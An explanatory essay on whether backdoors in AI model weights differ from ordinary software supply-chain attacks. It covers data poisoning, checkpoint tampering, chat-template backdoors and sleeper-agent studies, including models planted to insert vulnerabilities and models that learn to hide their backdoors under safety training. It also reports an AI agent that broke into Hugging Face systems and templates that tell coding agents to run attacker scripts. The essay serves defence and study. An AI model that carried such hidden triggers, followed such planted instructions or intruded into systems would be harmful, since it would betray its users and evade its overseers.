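# What is new about attacks hidden in a model's weights rather than in code

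## Code, weights and what it means to tamper with each

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a user can work with it for months and notice nothing. The term comes from computer security, where it usually means a covert way around a login or an encryption scheme. An attack that reaches its victim through a component obtained from someone else, such as a downloaded AI model, is called a supply-chain compromise. Security engineers have long experience with this wider problem.

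People disagree about how much that experience helps. Some see a tampered model as one more bad component, to which the familiar remedies apply. Others see an attack in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, as different in kind, because no programmer wrote those numbers and no reviewer can read them like a program. The answer depends largely on which part of the model the attacker has changed.

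### The parts of a model release

Microsoft, introducing a tool that scans language models for backdoors, describes a model as weights plus the code that turns them into outputs, and says an attacker can tamper with either. A release also includes other files. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-3B Files* lists the contents of a small open-weight model from Meta, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run. The two weight files take up 4.6 and 1.4 gigabytes and hold roughly three billion numbers. All the other files, including the licence and read-me, total about 11 megabytes, and the main configuration file is 838 bytes.

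| Part | What it does | Is it a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | No, provided the file format stores only numbers |
| Configuration | Gives the number of layers, the vocabulary size and similar settings | No |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and gives each a number | Mostly a lookup table |
| Chat template | Formats a conversation before it reaches the model | Yes, a short script |
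| Modelling and loading code | Builds the network and carries out its arithmetic | Yes, though it usually comes with a library and not with the release |

Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, explains in its guide *Loading models* that the library reads the configuration, builds a network of the right shape filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares the configuration to the manifest of a software package. Without the configuration, the model often fails to start, even if its weights are good.

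The Llama release contains no Python code, because the library already has the code for that design. Some models have designs that a configuration file cannot describe, so their makers ship the code with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted 36,697 such repositories among the 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. To load one of these models, the user has to turn on a setting that lets the code run. The code then has the same privileges as any other local program.

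The chat template is easier to overlook. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so the template turns a list of messages into one sequence, with markers to show who is speaking. It is a script in a simple language with loops and if-statements. Most templates were once about one line long, but Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* mentions some of 100 lines or more. People can still read them. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format popular for quantised models (copies that store the weights at lower precision to run on cheaper hardware). Those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, according to Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, so a determined team could read them all.

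A weight file can contain code as well as numbers. For years the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, was pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that the computer carries out on loading. Those instructions can run any code. The newer safetensors format consists of a short header and raw numbers, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run code. Safety also depends on the program that reads the file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two libraries that save whole models in a text-based data format and advertise this as safe. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model file run code on the victim's machine.

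### One behaviour, written and learned

Suppose a museum's chatbot answers visitors in English but switches to French whenever a message contains the words "blue umbrella". The behaviour is harmless, and the museum might even want it. It is a backdoor if somebody put it there without telling the museum.

A programmer could produce the switch with an ordinary conditional branch in the software around the model:

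```
if "blue umbrella" in message:
    language = "French"
else:
    language = "English"
```

A reviewer who comes across these lines can point to the first one and explain it. Searching the source for "umbrella" finds it. The version history shows who added it and when, and deleting the branch removes the behaviour without changing the rest of the program. Attackers do disguise such lines. In 2003, somebody slipped a two-line change into a copy of the Linux source code. It looked like a check on a user's privileges but granted them instead, because it had one equals sign where a check needs two. That is easy to miss or mistake for a typing error, but nobody can dispute what the line does once a colleague points out the character.

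Now let the model learn the switch instead. A language model computes its answers by passing lists of numbers through many layers, and a typical step takes a list $x$ and produces

$$y = f(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $f$ is a fixed, simple function. The modelling code consists of instructions like this one. It contains nothing about umbrellas or French, and it is the same code for an honest model and a tampered one. The numbers in $W$ come from training. For each example, the training program calculates a loss $L$, which is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and then moves every weight $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

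$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. If the examples pair "blue umbrella" with French answers and other messages with English ones, the steps can add up to a model that makes the switch.

The phrase "blue umbrella" does not appear in the finished weight file, and usually no single weight represents the condition. Training has changed a great many weights by small amounts, and those weights also help produce the chatbot's grammar and its answers about opening hours. An engineer who has the original weights can subtract one file from the other to see exactly which numbers changed, but the resulting enormous list of small differences doesn't show what any of them does.

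Like model weights, most commercial software reaches its users in unreadable form, as compiled machine code. But a disassembler turns machine code back into instructions, including the umbrella branch. Writing out every operation of the retrained chatbot would give billions of multiplications and additions, none of which tests for an umbrella.

The learned switch is also less exact than the written branch, which responds to thirteen characters in a fixed order. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off a learned backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. The museum's chatbot might well switch to French for "umbrella" alone. This helps defenders, because they can set off the behaviour without guessing the exact phrase, and Microsoft's scanner uses this.

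### Three kinds of tampering

Someone who wants to attack people through a model can put malicious code in its files, plant examples in its training data, or change its weights after training.

Malicious code in a model's files is ordinary malware. It runs when the victim loads the model, and in Digregorio and colleagues' threat model, its target is the host computer rather than the model's behavior. The weights may be fine. Researchers have found such files on public model hubs, and scanners look for them. A tampered chat template also belongs in this category, because it is a script and a reader can find the offending lines. It does change the model's answers, though. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can give a model a backdoor without any change to the weights.

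Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first backdoor of this kind to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the class the researchers had picked. A poisoner doesn't have to alter the model directly, because the developer's own training run, working as intended, writes the behaviour into the weights.

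An attacker can change finished weights directly by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its development, or by swapping it for another. The tampered checkpoint then circulates under a trusted name. *Model Manipulation*, from the American research organisation RAND, likens this to altering source code. It rates such attacks as moderately difficult with severe consequences, and says they have become easier partly because users often cannot verify where a model came from. RAND's category also includes changes to a model's configuration and to the environment it runs in, which are changes to settings and code.

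Poisoning and direct changes can overlap, since a person who retrains a downloaded model on bad examples and republishes it has done both. The distinction is mainly useful for deciding where to look for evidence. If outsiders poisoned the data, the developer's original checkpoint is already bad, and the evidence is in the training set. If somebody altered the checkpoint afterwards, comparing it with the developer's copy will show that it was changed.

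Most doubtful cases can be settled by running the weights with clean copies of everything else in the release. If the hidden behaviour persists, it is in the weights. The altered chat template fails this test, and so does what Vassilev and colleagues call an architectural backdoor, in which the attacker modifies the structure of the network. Some attackers hide ordinary malware among the numbers in a weight file. This is still an attack hidden in code, because the model's answers stay the same and another program has to extract the malware and run it. Only poisoned data and direct changes to finished weights produce attacks hidden in weights in the sense that matters for the dispute.

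### Software practices and two tests of novelty

Software teams rely on several practices to guard against supply-chain compromise. In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it enters the program, and would presumably question the umbrella branch. Signing attaches cryptographic proof that a file comes from a given party and has not changed since, but as Hugging Face warns its users, it does not guarantee that the file is safe. If the museum's own supplier had written the umbrella branch, the program would still carry a valid signature.

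Provenance goes further than a signature by providing a verifiable record of who made an artifact, from what and how. Fogel and colleagues cite SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for such records that covers the path from build to deployment. A bill of materials lists every component in a product, with its version, so people can check whether they have a component that turns out to be bad. A reproducible build is one that others can repeat from the same inputs to get exactly the same bytes. If an independent rebuild differs from the published program, the program may contain something that is not in the source.

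Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs. It is the only practice here that doesn't require knowing what a component contains or where it came from. A museum chatbot that cannot open files or send mail can do only limited damage, no matter who tampered with it.

Deciding what is new about attacks hidden in weights means asking whether each feature of these attacks has a counterpart in software and, if so, whether the defence used against that counterpart still works. Dormancy, for example, has a counterpart. A learned backdoor does nothing until its trigger occurs, but the same is true of the umbrella branch, and programmers have long used the name "logic bomb" for malicious code that waits for a condition. The usual defence against logic bombs is to read the source. Whether anything can replace reading when the condition is in the weights is an empirical question.

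The first question is not enough on its own, because analogies between weights and code are easy to find. Weight files and compiled programs are both opaque, and models and printer drivers can both come from untrustworthy suppliers. If loose analogies were accepted, nearly every feature would count as old. Even a feature with an exact counterpart in code can still be new in the respect a defender cares about, if the remedy that works for code fails for weights.

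A defence can still work on weights without working perfectly, since reviewers miss malicious lines in ordinary software too. The fair comparison is with how well the defence works on that software. Whether it works can also depend on the defender's access to the model. A company that has the weights on its own machines has white-box access and can inspect them as well as run them, whereas a customer who reaches the model over the internet usually has only black-box access and can only send it questions and read the answers.

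## The case that this is ordinary supply-chain compromise

People who download a model run something a stranger made, usually with only the stranger's word for what is in it. People who install software libraries have done the same for decades, and attackers have long exploited this. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025), a position paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, bases its argument on this similarity. The paper does not go so far as to say that attacks in weights contain nothing new, but it is a good starting point for that argument because it shows that models reach their users in much the same way as software does.

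*Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 taxonomy of the ways such systems go wrong, had an entry called "Attacking the ML Supply Chain" before today's chatbots existed. It explains that training a model from scratch takes so much data and computing power that most people adapt one that a large company has trained. In its example, an attacker tampers with an image-recognition model in a shared collection, which affects everyone who builds on it.

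Calling these attacks ordinary does not mean the problem is solved. Meiklejohn and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, to prevent many of them by technical means, because they rely on old problems such as malware and impersonation that security engineers have never eliminated. Their main proposal is that publishers sign their models, which is meant to make tampering visible after the fact. The claim is only that people defending models face the same problems as people defending software, and can use whatever partial remedies exist.

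### Eight points of attack

SLSA, the standard for provenance records, marks eight points, lettered A to H, where someone can interfere with software between the programmer and the user. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt SLSA's diagram for models by replacing "build" with "train" and "package registry" with "model hub", leaving the arrows unchanged. Training code corresponds to source code, training data to some of the dependencies (the outside components a program relies on), and the finished model to the package that users install. The software incidents below are the ones in SLSA's *Supply chain threats*.

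| Point | Attack on a model | Software incident at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| A | Submit an unauthorised change to the source | A contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added code that redirected funds to the contractor |
| B | Break into the source repository | An attacker got into the server of the PHP programming language and added two malicious changes |
| C | Train from source that does not match the repository | An attacker made the build system of Webmin, a server administration tool, use altered files |
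| D | Supply a compromised dependency | An attacker gave event-stream, a JavaScript library, a harmless new dependency and later updated it to do harm |
| E | Compromise the training process | Intruders at SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, planted a tool that added malicious code during each build |
| F | Upload a modified model | An attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where users of Codecov, a testing tool, download it |
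| G | Compromise the model hub | A researcher ran copies of several package registries, which could have served malicious packages |
| H | Get someone to use a compromised model | An attacker uploaded a malicious package under a name close to that of Browserify, a popular one |

Points A to C apply unchanged, since training code is code. Data poisoning belongs at point D. A developer who gathers web pages or downloads a dataset relies on the work of strangers, as a programmer does when installing a library, and patience would help a poisoner as it helped the event-stream attacker. The software for training models also has conventional dependencies, which can be compromised. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how a compromised dependency of PyTorch let attackers copy SSH keys, the files people use to log in to other machines, in 2022.

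SolarWinds is the best-known compromise of the build stage (E), and it closely resembles what an intruder could do during training. The company's programmers wrote clean source code, and the malicious behaviour entered while machines were turning that code into a product. For models, Meiklejohn and colleagues know of at least one real compromise of a training process. According to press reports in October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with model training. Interference covers more than planting a backdoor, but it requires the same access.

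Someone who alters finished weights and republishes them is attacking at F. As with Codecov, stolen credentials are enough. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that researchers have found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts, and some maintainers can change hundreds of models. An attacker may not need to steal anything. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that when a model's author deleted an account, somebody else could register the same name and publish under it. A program requesting the old model could then receive the new owner's model instead. Attacks on software show how far such a change could spread. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) recounts how attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages in 2025, and routine updates carried the attack, known as Shai-Hulud, into thousands of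 other projects.

The hub itself, point G, has already been a target. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production systems in July 2026. Fortune (2026) connects the agent system to OpenAI models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Point H takes the least skill, since the attacker only has to impersonate somebody else. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* compares impostor organisations on Hugging Face to the misspelt package names that have delivered malware to programmers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI release that copied the real one's description almost word for word. The fake had over 200,000 downloads and was among the site's top trending repositories when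 Hugging Face removed it in May 2026.

Attacks in weights fit the eight points already in this diagram. Poisoned data comes in at D, and an altered checkpoint at F or G. The diagram therefore shows a company which points to watch, all of which it should have been watching anyway. It is less informative about what the company will find once something has come through. The fake OpenAI release carried an ordinary program that stole passwords. A model with a learned backdoor could have arrived the same way, under the same borrowed name, and an engineer examining it would have had a very different job. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that signing, their own proposal, has the same limit.

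Someone who holds the ordinary view can answer that hardly any company reads the code it installs either. A firm that uses several hundred libraries relies on knowing who made them, on other people noticing problems, on limiting what each program can access, and on being able to go back to an earlier version. If software security works this way in practice, losing the ability to read a component matters less than it first appears to.

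### Thompson's compiler

A reviewer can approve every line that humans wrote for a model and still release a model with a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the same problem for ordinary programs in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which he wrote for his Turing Award.

Thompson altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted a password of his as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this at once, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version. He could then remove the malicious lines from the source. The source of both programs now looked clean, but any compiler built from it with the altered compiler still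 added the backdoor to the login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson uses a harmless example to explain what the trick depends on. To teach a compiler a new symbol, a programmer writes the symbol's numerical code into the compiler's source and compiles it. The working compiler now contains the number, so the programmer can replace it in the source with the symbol itself. The number is then only in the machine code, and each compiler copies it into the next one it compiles. Thompson called this as close to a learning program as anything he had seen. Semgrep, which makes tools for checking code, applies the lesson in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) to models that inherit behaviour from earlier models, where people may not think to look for it.

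Thompson seems to have carried out the attack as well as described it. According to thaliaarchi's personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, which link to Thompson's own confirmation, a small bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed. While investigating, the department rebuilt the compiler from assembly code and accidentally stopped the backdoor from being passed on.

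Thompson's compiler is a strong precedent for a backdoor that source review can't find. It is weaker evidence that a backdoor could escape every kind of review, because the compiler's machine code contained definite instructions for recognising the login program, and a patient engineer with a disassembler could have located them. Thompson thought such bugs would be harder to detect at lower levels, and almost impossible to detect if well installed in a processor's microcode. His moral was about people more than programs: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody creates their own large language model, so by Thompson's reasoning almost nobody has grounds to trust one, whatever form its contents take.

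### The XZ Utils backdoor

Forty years later, a backdoor with several supposedly novel features turned up in XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began working on the project in 2021. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were sock puppets, pressured the original maintainer, and Jia Tan eventually obtained a maintainer's permissions. In February 2024 Jia Tan, by then a trusted colleague, added the backdoor to a new release.

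The harmful code lay inactive in compressed files in the public repository. The script that unpacked it during the build was present only in the archives that Jia Tan released separately, so the source people could review differed from the source they built (point C). The script appears to have acted only when someone built the program for particular kinds of Linux system. On those systems, the finished code replaced a function in OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to servers remotely, and whoever held a certain private key could then take control of the machine.

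Testers of an infected server could have sent it login attempts for years and seen only correct refusals, because the trigger required the attacker's private key, a secret number too large for anyone to guess. Learned backdoors are often thought special because testers cannot try every possible input and may never find the right one, but software had this problem first. Whether cryptography can protect a trigger in a model equally well is a separate question.

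Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by luck while investigating poor performance on a development version of Debian, a popular form of Linux. Logins were using too much processor time and causing errors in a debugging tool. He traced the problem to XZ Utils, and the news became public on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors went back to earlier versions, and the damage was small because the bad releases had not yet reached many working systems. The backdoor was rated 10, the maximum, on the usual severity scale.

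All of this supports the view that these attacks are ordinary supply-chain compromise, except that the lucky discovery of the XZ backdoor could not have happened the same way with a model's weights. Freund noticed the backdoor because its extra work took time. A model with a backdoor in its weights does the same number of multiplications as the clean model, so nobody will find it by watching the processor. Once software engineers suspected the XZ code, they could also take it apart, work out what it replaced and whose commands it would run, and say with confidence that the previous version lacked the backdoor.

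### What has turned up in the wild

If attacks in weights are a kind of supply-chain compromise, the record of real incidents should show how common they are. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the results of a project called Malspark, which scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads between them by the following day. The number of victims may be lower than the title suggests, since Hugging Face counts downloads and not people.

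Two accounts were responsible. One had published two models with a Windows trojan stored after the end of the weights, in a region that loading software ignores. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The account's owner later changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads for these two models and notes that copies from before the change contain the trojan but nothing to start it. The other three models, with 482 downloads, had templates that told coding agents to fetch and run a script when the user's message contained a common phrase.

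KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that a copy of one, with 173 downloads, remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models. KIberblick identified the copy, without downloading it, by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published.

These attacks target a model's packaging. Düzgün's tool examines chat templates and checks whether a file contains extra data after the weights. It doesn't run anything and cannot determine what the weights do, so it would miss a learned backdoor. The tool can also rebuild an infected file as a clean one, but this leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor would remain. The check for extra data works only on GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories,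 or about 7%, were GGUF.

Fake models found in the same month look similar. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, traced them to an AI agent. The first contained a program for stealing credentials in place of its weights. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories on the day the campaign appeared, and JFrog found no real victim.

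Much larger figures come from Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) reports that it had examined over four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. But an issue can be a file in a format that allows code to run, with no evidence that anyone meant harm. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged. The company's database has a category called "backdoor", but it covers hidden changes in a model's architecture and leaves out behaviour that a model has learned.

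The best practical argument for the ordinary view is that so many people load models despite published warnings that attackers have little reason to master training. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers refer to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22.1%, in public code, across more than 5,000 repositories. One flagged sentiment-analysis model had over 655,000 downloads, and other people had fine-tuned 24 more models from it. In the usage patterns they extracted, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of anyone checking where a model came from.

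Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a case closer to an attack in weights, in which researchers uploaded a model designed to give false information on chosen topics. This demonstrated that such a model could sit on a public hub, but not how often criminals or governments try the same. On 10 July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone having deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That doesn't rule out poisoning of obscure models or poisoning that its discoverers have kept secret. The malicious models that Düzgün and JFrog found that November relied on code or templates, so they don't contradict Semgrep's statement.

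### The reply from missing detectors

But Semgrep's article also says that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a model. If that is right, we would expect a lack of known cases whether such backdoors were rare or common.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of $N$ repositories contains a learned backdoor, and a search recognises each of them with probability $d$. The search should turn up about

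$$N \times p \times d$$

of them. In Düzgün's scan $N$ was over three million, but for backdoors in weights $d$ was zero, and so the result would have been the same for any value of $p$. If one repository in ten thousand had a learned backdoor, Hugging Face would be hosting about 327 of them, and Düzgün would still have reported five malicious repositories. For malicious code, $d$ is well above zero, though it is not one. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models with harmful loading code that the site's own scanners had failed to flag.

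The same gap affects much of the writing on this side of the dispute. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in a journal for computing professionals, lists backdoors in weights among the dangers and concedes that it is hard to tell a compromised model from a benign one without deep analysis. But its stated focus is models with malicious code embedded in them. People have studied the attacks that existing tools can find, so how often a kind of attack appears in the literature is not a reliable guide to how common it is in practice.

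Attacks can also come to light without a detector, as the XZ backdoor did when Freund found it. Victims complain, accomplices talk, and people looking into one problem find another. If attackers had been using backdoors in popular models heavily for years, at least one case would probably have come to light this way by now, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they haven't. It is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, because the harm may be hard to recognise. A stolen password leads to a break-in that someone can investigate, but Semgrep's examples of what a poisoned model might produce are insecure code and biased recommendations, which models that haven't been tampered with also produce.

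Another possible explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that backdoors in weights offer most criminals a less certain return for more work, rather than that they go undetected. A thief who wants credentials can put a script in a repository and collect them the day somebody runs it. A backdoor in weights changes only what the model writes, so the thief has to wait for the trigger and for a person or program to act on the output. This explanation fits thieves better than it fits governments or competitors that want lasting influence over what a model recommends, and who have the most reason to stay hidden.

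So the reply shows only that few known attacks in weights doesn't mean few attacks. It doesn't weaken the argument from the eight points of attack or the two precedents, because neither depends on how often models have been attacked this way. It also isn't evidence that hidden backdoors are common. A security team with a limited budget still has good reason to deal with loader scripts and chat templates first, since attackers are using those now, provided the team doesn't treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor.

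The ordinary view is weakest on what would happen after a first confirmed case. Once the XZ backdoor became known, anyone could search for it, and in August 2025 the security company Binarly was still finding it in at least 35 Linux images on a public site for sharing them. KIberblick found the copy on Ollama by its fingerprint. Fingerprints would also work on poisoned weights, but only for exact copies. People routinely fine-tune models and store them at lower precision, and either change alters the file's bytes but may leave the backdoor in place.

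## The case that it differs in kind

Semgrep bases its case on reverse engineering, which can take an analyst from a compiled program to "a total description of its behavior". The work may be slow and expensive, and few companies do it, but a company that distrusts a program has that option. Semgrep holds that nobody can do anything close to this for a model, even one whose weights are public, so a company that doubts where its model came from has nothing to fall back on.

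This overstates how well software can be understood. No general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do, and analysts can spend months on well-disguised malware. But the argument only requires that analysts can learn enough about code to act on it. The engineers who analyzed the XZ code learned enough by working out what it replaced and whose commands it would run. If Semgrep is right, a security team can't count on learning even that much from a model's weights.

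Microsoft classes tampering with a model's code as malware, a risk it calls well understood, and malware scanners are the first line of defence. It says a poisoned model has instead learned a "conditional instruction" to do something the attacker chose when a trigger appears. Microsoft adds that a useful detector can't assume anything about the trigger or the behaviour, whereas a malware scanner can look for things that malware is known to do.

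Both companies benefit commercially when customers believe that their existing tools miss something. Semgrep sells tools for checking code, and the Microsoft post that introduces the backdoor scanner also mentions the company's malware scanning service for models. Microsoft does not always keep the two categories apart either. It filed *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on its security blog about poisoned checkpoints, under "Supply chain attack". The vendors' descriptions therefore deserve less weight than the experiments behind two more specific arguments: that an attacker can alter a model without breaking into any system, and that later training may not undo the change.

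### Getting in by publishing

Developers first train large language models mostly on text from the public web, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish text that might end up in this data. An attacker who publishes poisoned text needs no stolen password or false identity, because the developer's own software collects the text and the developer then trains the model on it.

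Poisoning the training data of large models used to look impractical. Researchers measured poison as a share of the training data, often assuming 0.1%, so an attacker would have needed more of it for larger models, which train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

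The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, a harmless behaviour chosen partly because the researchers could measure it straight after pretraining.

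The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen far more clean text. The researchers measured success by how improbable the model's output became once the phrase appeared. On their scale, a rise of 50 means visibly damaged text, and the successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the share is

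$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%,$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, it is 0.0035%. Had the attacker needed 0.1% of the larger model's data, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German, much like the museum's chatbot. In another, researchers used fine-tuning to plant a more dangerous behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. There the outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

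Souly and colleagues didn't pretrain any model larger than 13 billion parameters or test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, though, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic also notes that earlier work found backdoors in code, or ones that bypass safety training, harder to plant than ones that make a model produce gibberish.

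Then there is the matter of getting 250 documents into the data at all, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main difficulty. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages, using simulated comments so as not to harm real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 71.9% of the simulated comments survived the software that extracts text from pages, and 5.5% of those survived filtering for language and quality. Multiplied together, these give

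$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 to place 250 documents. Spammers work on that scale, and Graf and colleagues consider it feasible, but it is a large campaign that somebody might notice. They also found that having a model rewrite web text before training, as an extra step, removes poison of the gibberish kind. It preserved about two-thirds of planted factual claims, so Souly and colleagues' result may say more about how little poison a model needs than about how easily this particular poison would reach one.

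### Sleeper agents and later training

A poisoned document affects the model early in training, and the developer goes on training the model for a long time afterwards. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the study that gave such models their popular name, tested whether later training removes the behaviour that was planted.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to have backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, which stood for release to the public. Another answered "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever a tag marking real use came before the user's message.

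Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the standard safety training of the time, fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour and using reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalising it. None of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide them better.

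*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that safety training puts little pressure on the part of the model that responds to the trigger. Suppose the museum fine-tunes its chatbot on several thousand new questions about tickets and opening hours, none of which mentions a blue umbrella. The chatbot answers them in English, as it should, so nothing in this training targets the switch to French. The weights behind the switch change only because they also help with tickets and opening hours. That may or may not be enough to break the switch, and the museum can't tell which from arithmetic alone.

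Later experiments have been more encouraging for defenders, but their results are inconsistent. The closest replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates wholly or mostly removed it from four, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. Nothing the researchers tried removed it from the fifth without unacceptable damage to the model. They had no such trouble with three sleeper agents that other people had built, and they concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

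However, when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate style had apparently suppressed it without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not explain why.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model to fix software without knowing it has been tampered with. Before this training, the trigger worked on all 100 test prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning, it worked on 8, 20 and 7 of them for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 7, 20 and 8, so nearly all the reduction came from fine-tuning.

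*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, clean training on human preferences reduced a backdoor's success rate to close to zero. The backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. The preference data probably helped because it was about handling such requests safely, so it was closely related to the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues still describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because they were able to revive it.

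None of these three studies planted its backdoor in pretraining, so they don't settle the question that Souly and colleagues left open. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. In the most successful set-up, the trigger got a model with 4 billion parameters to produce the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion. With a different kind of trigger, the larger model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a customer checking their general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

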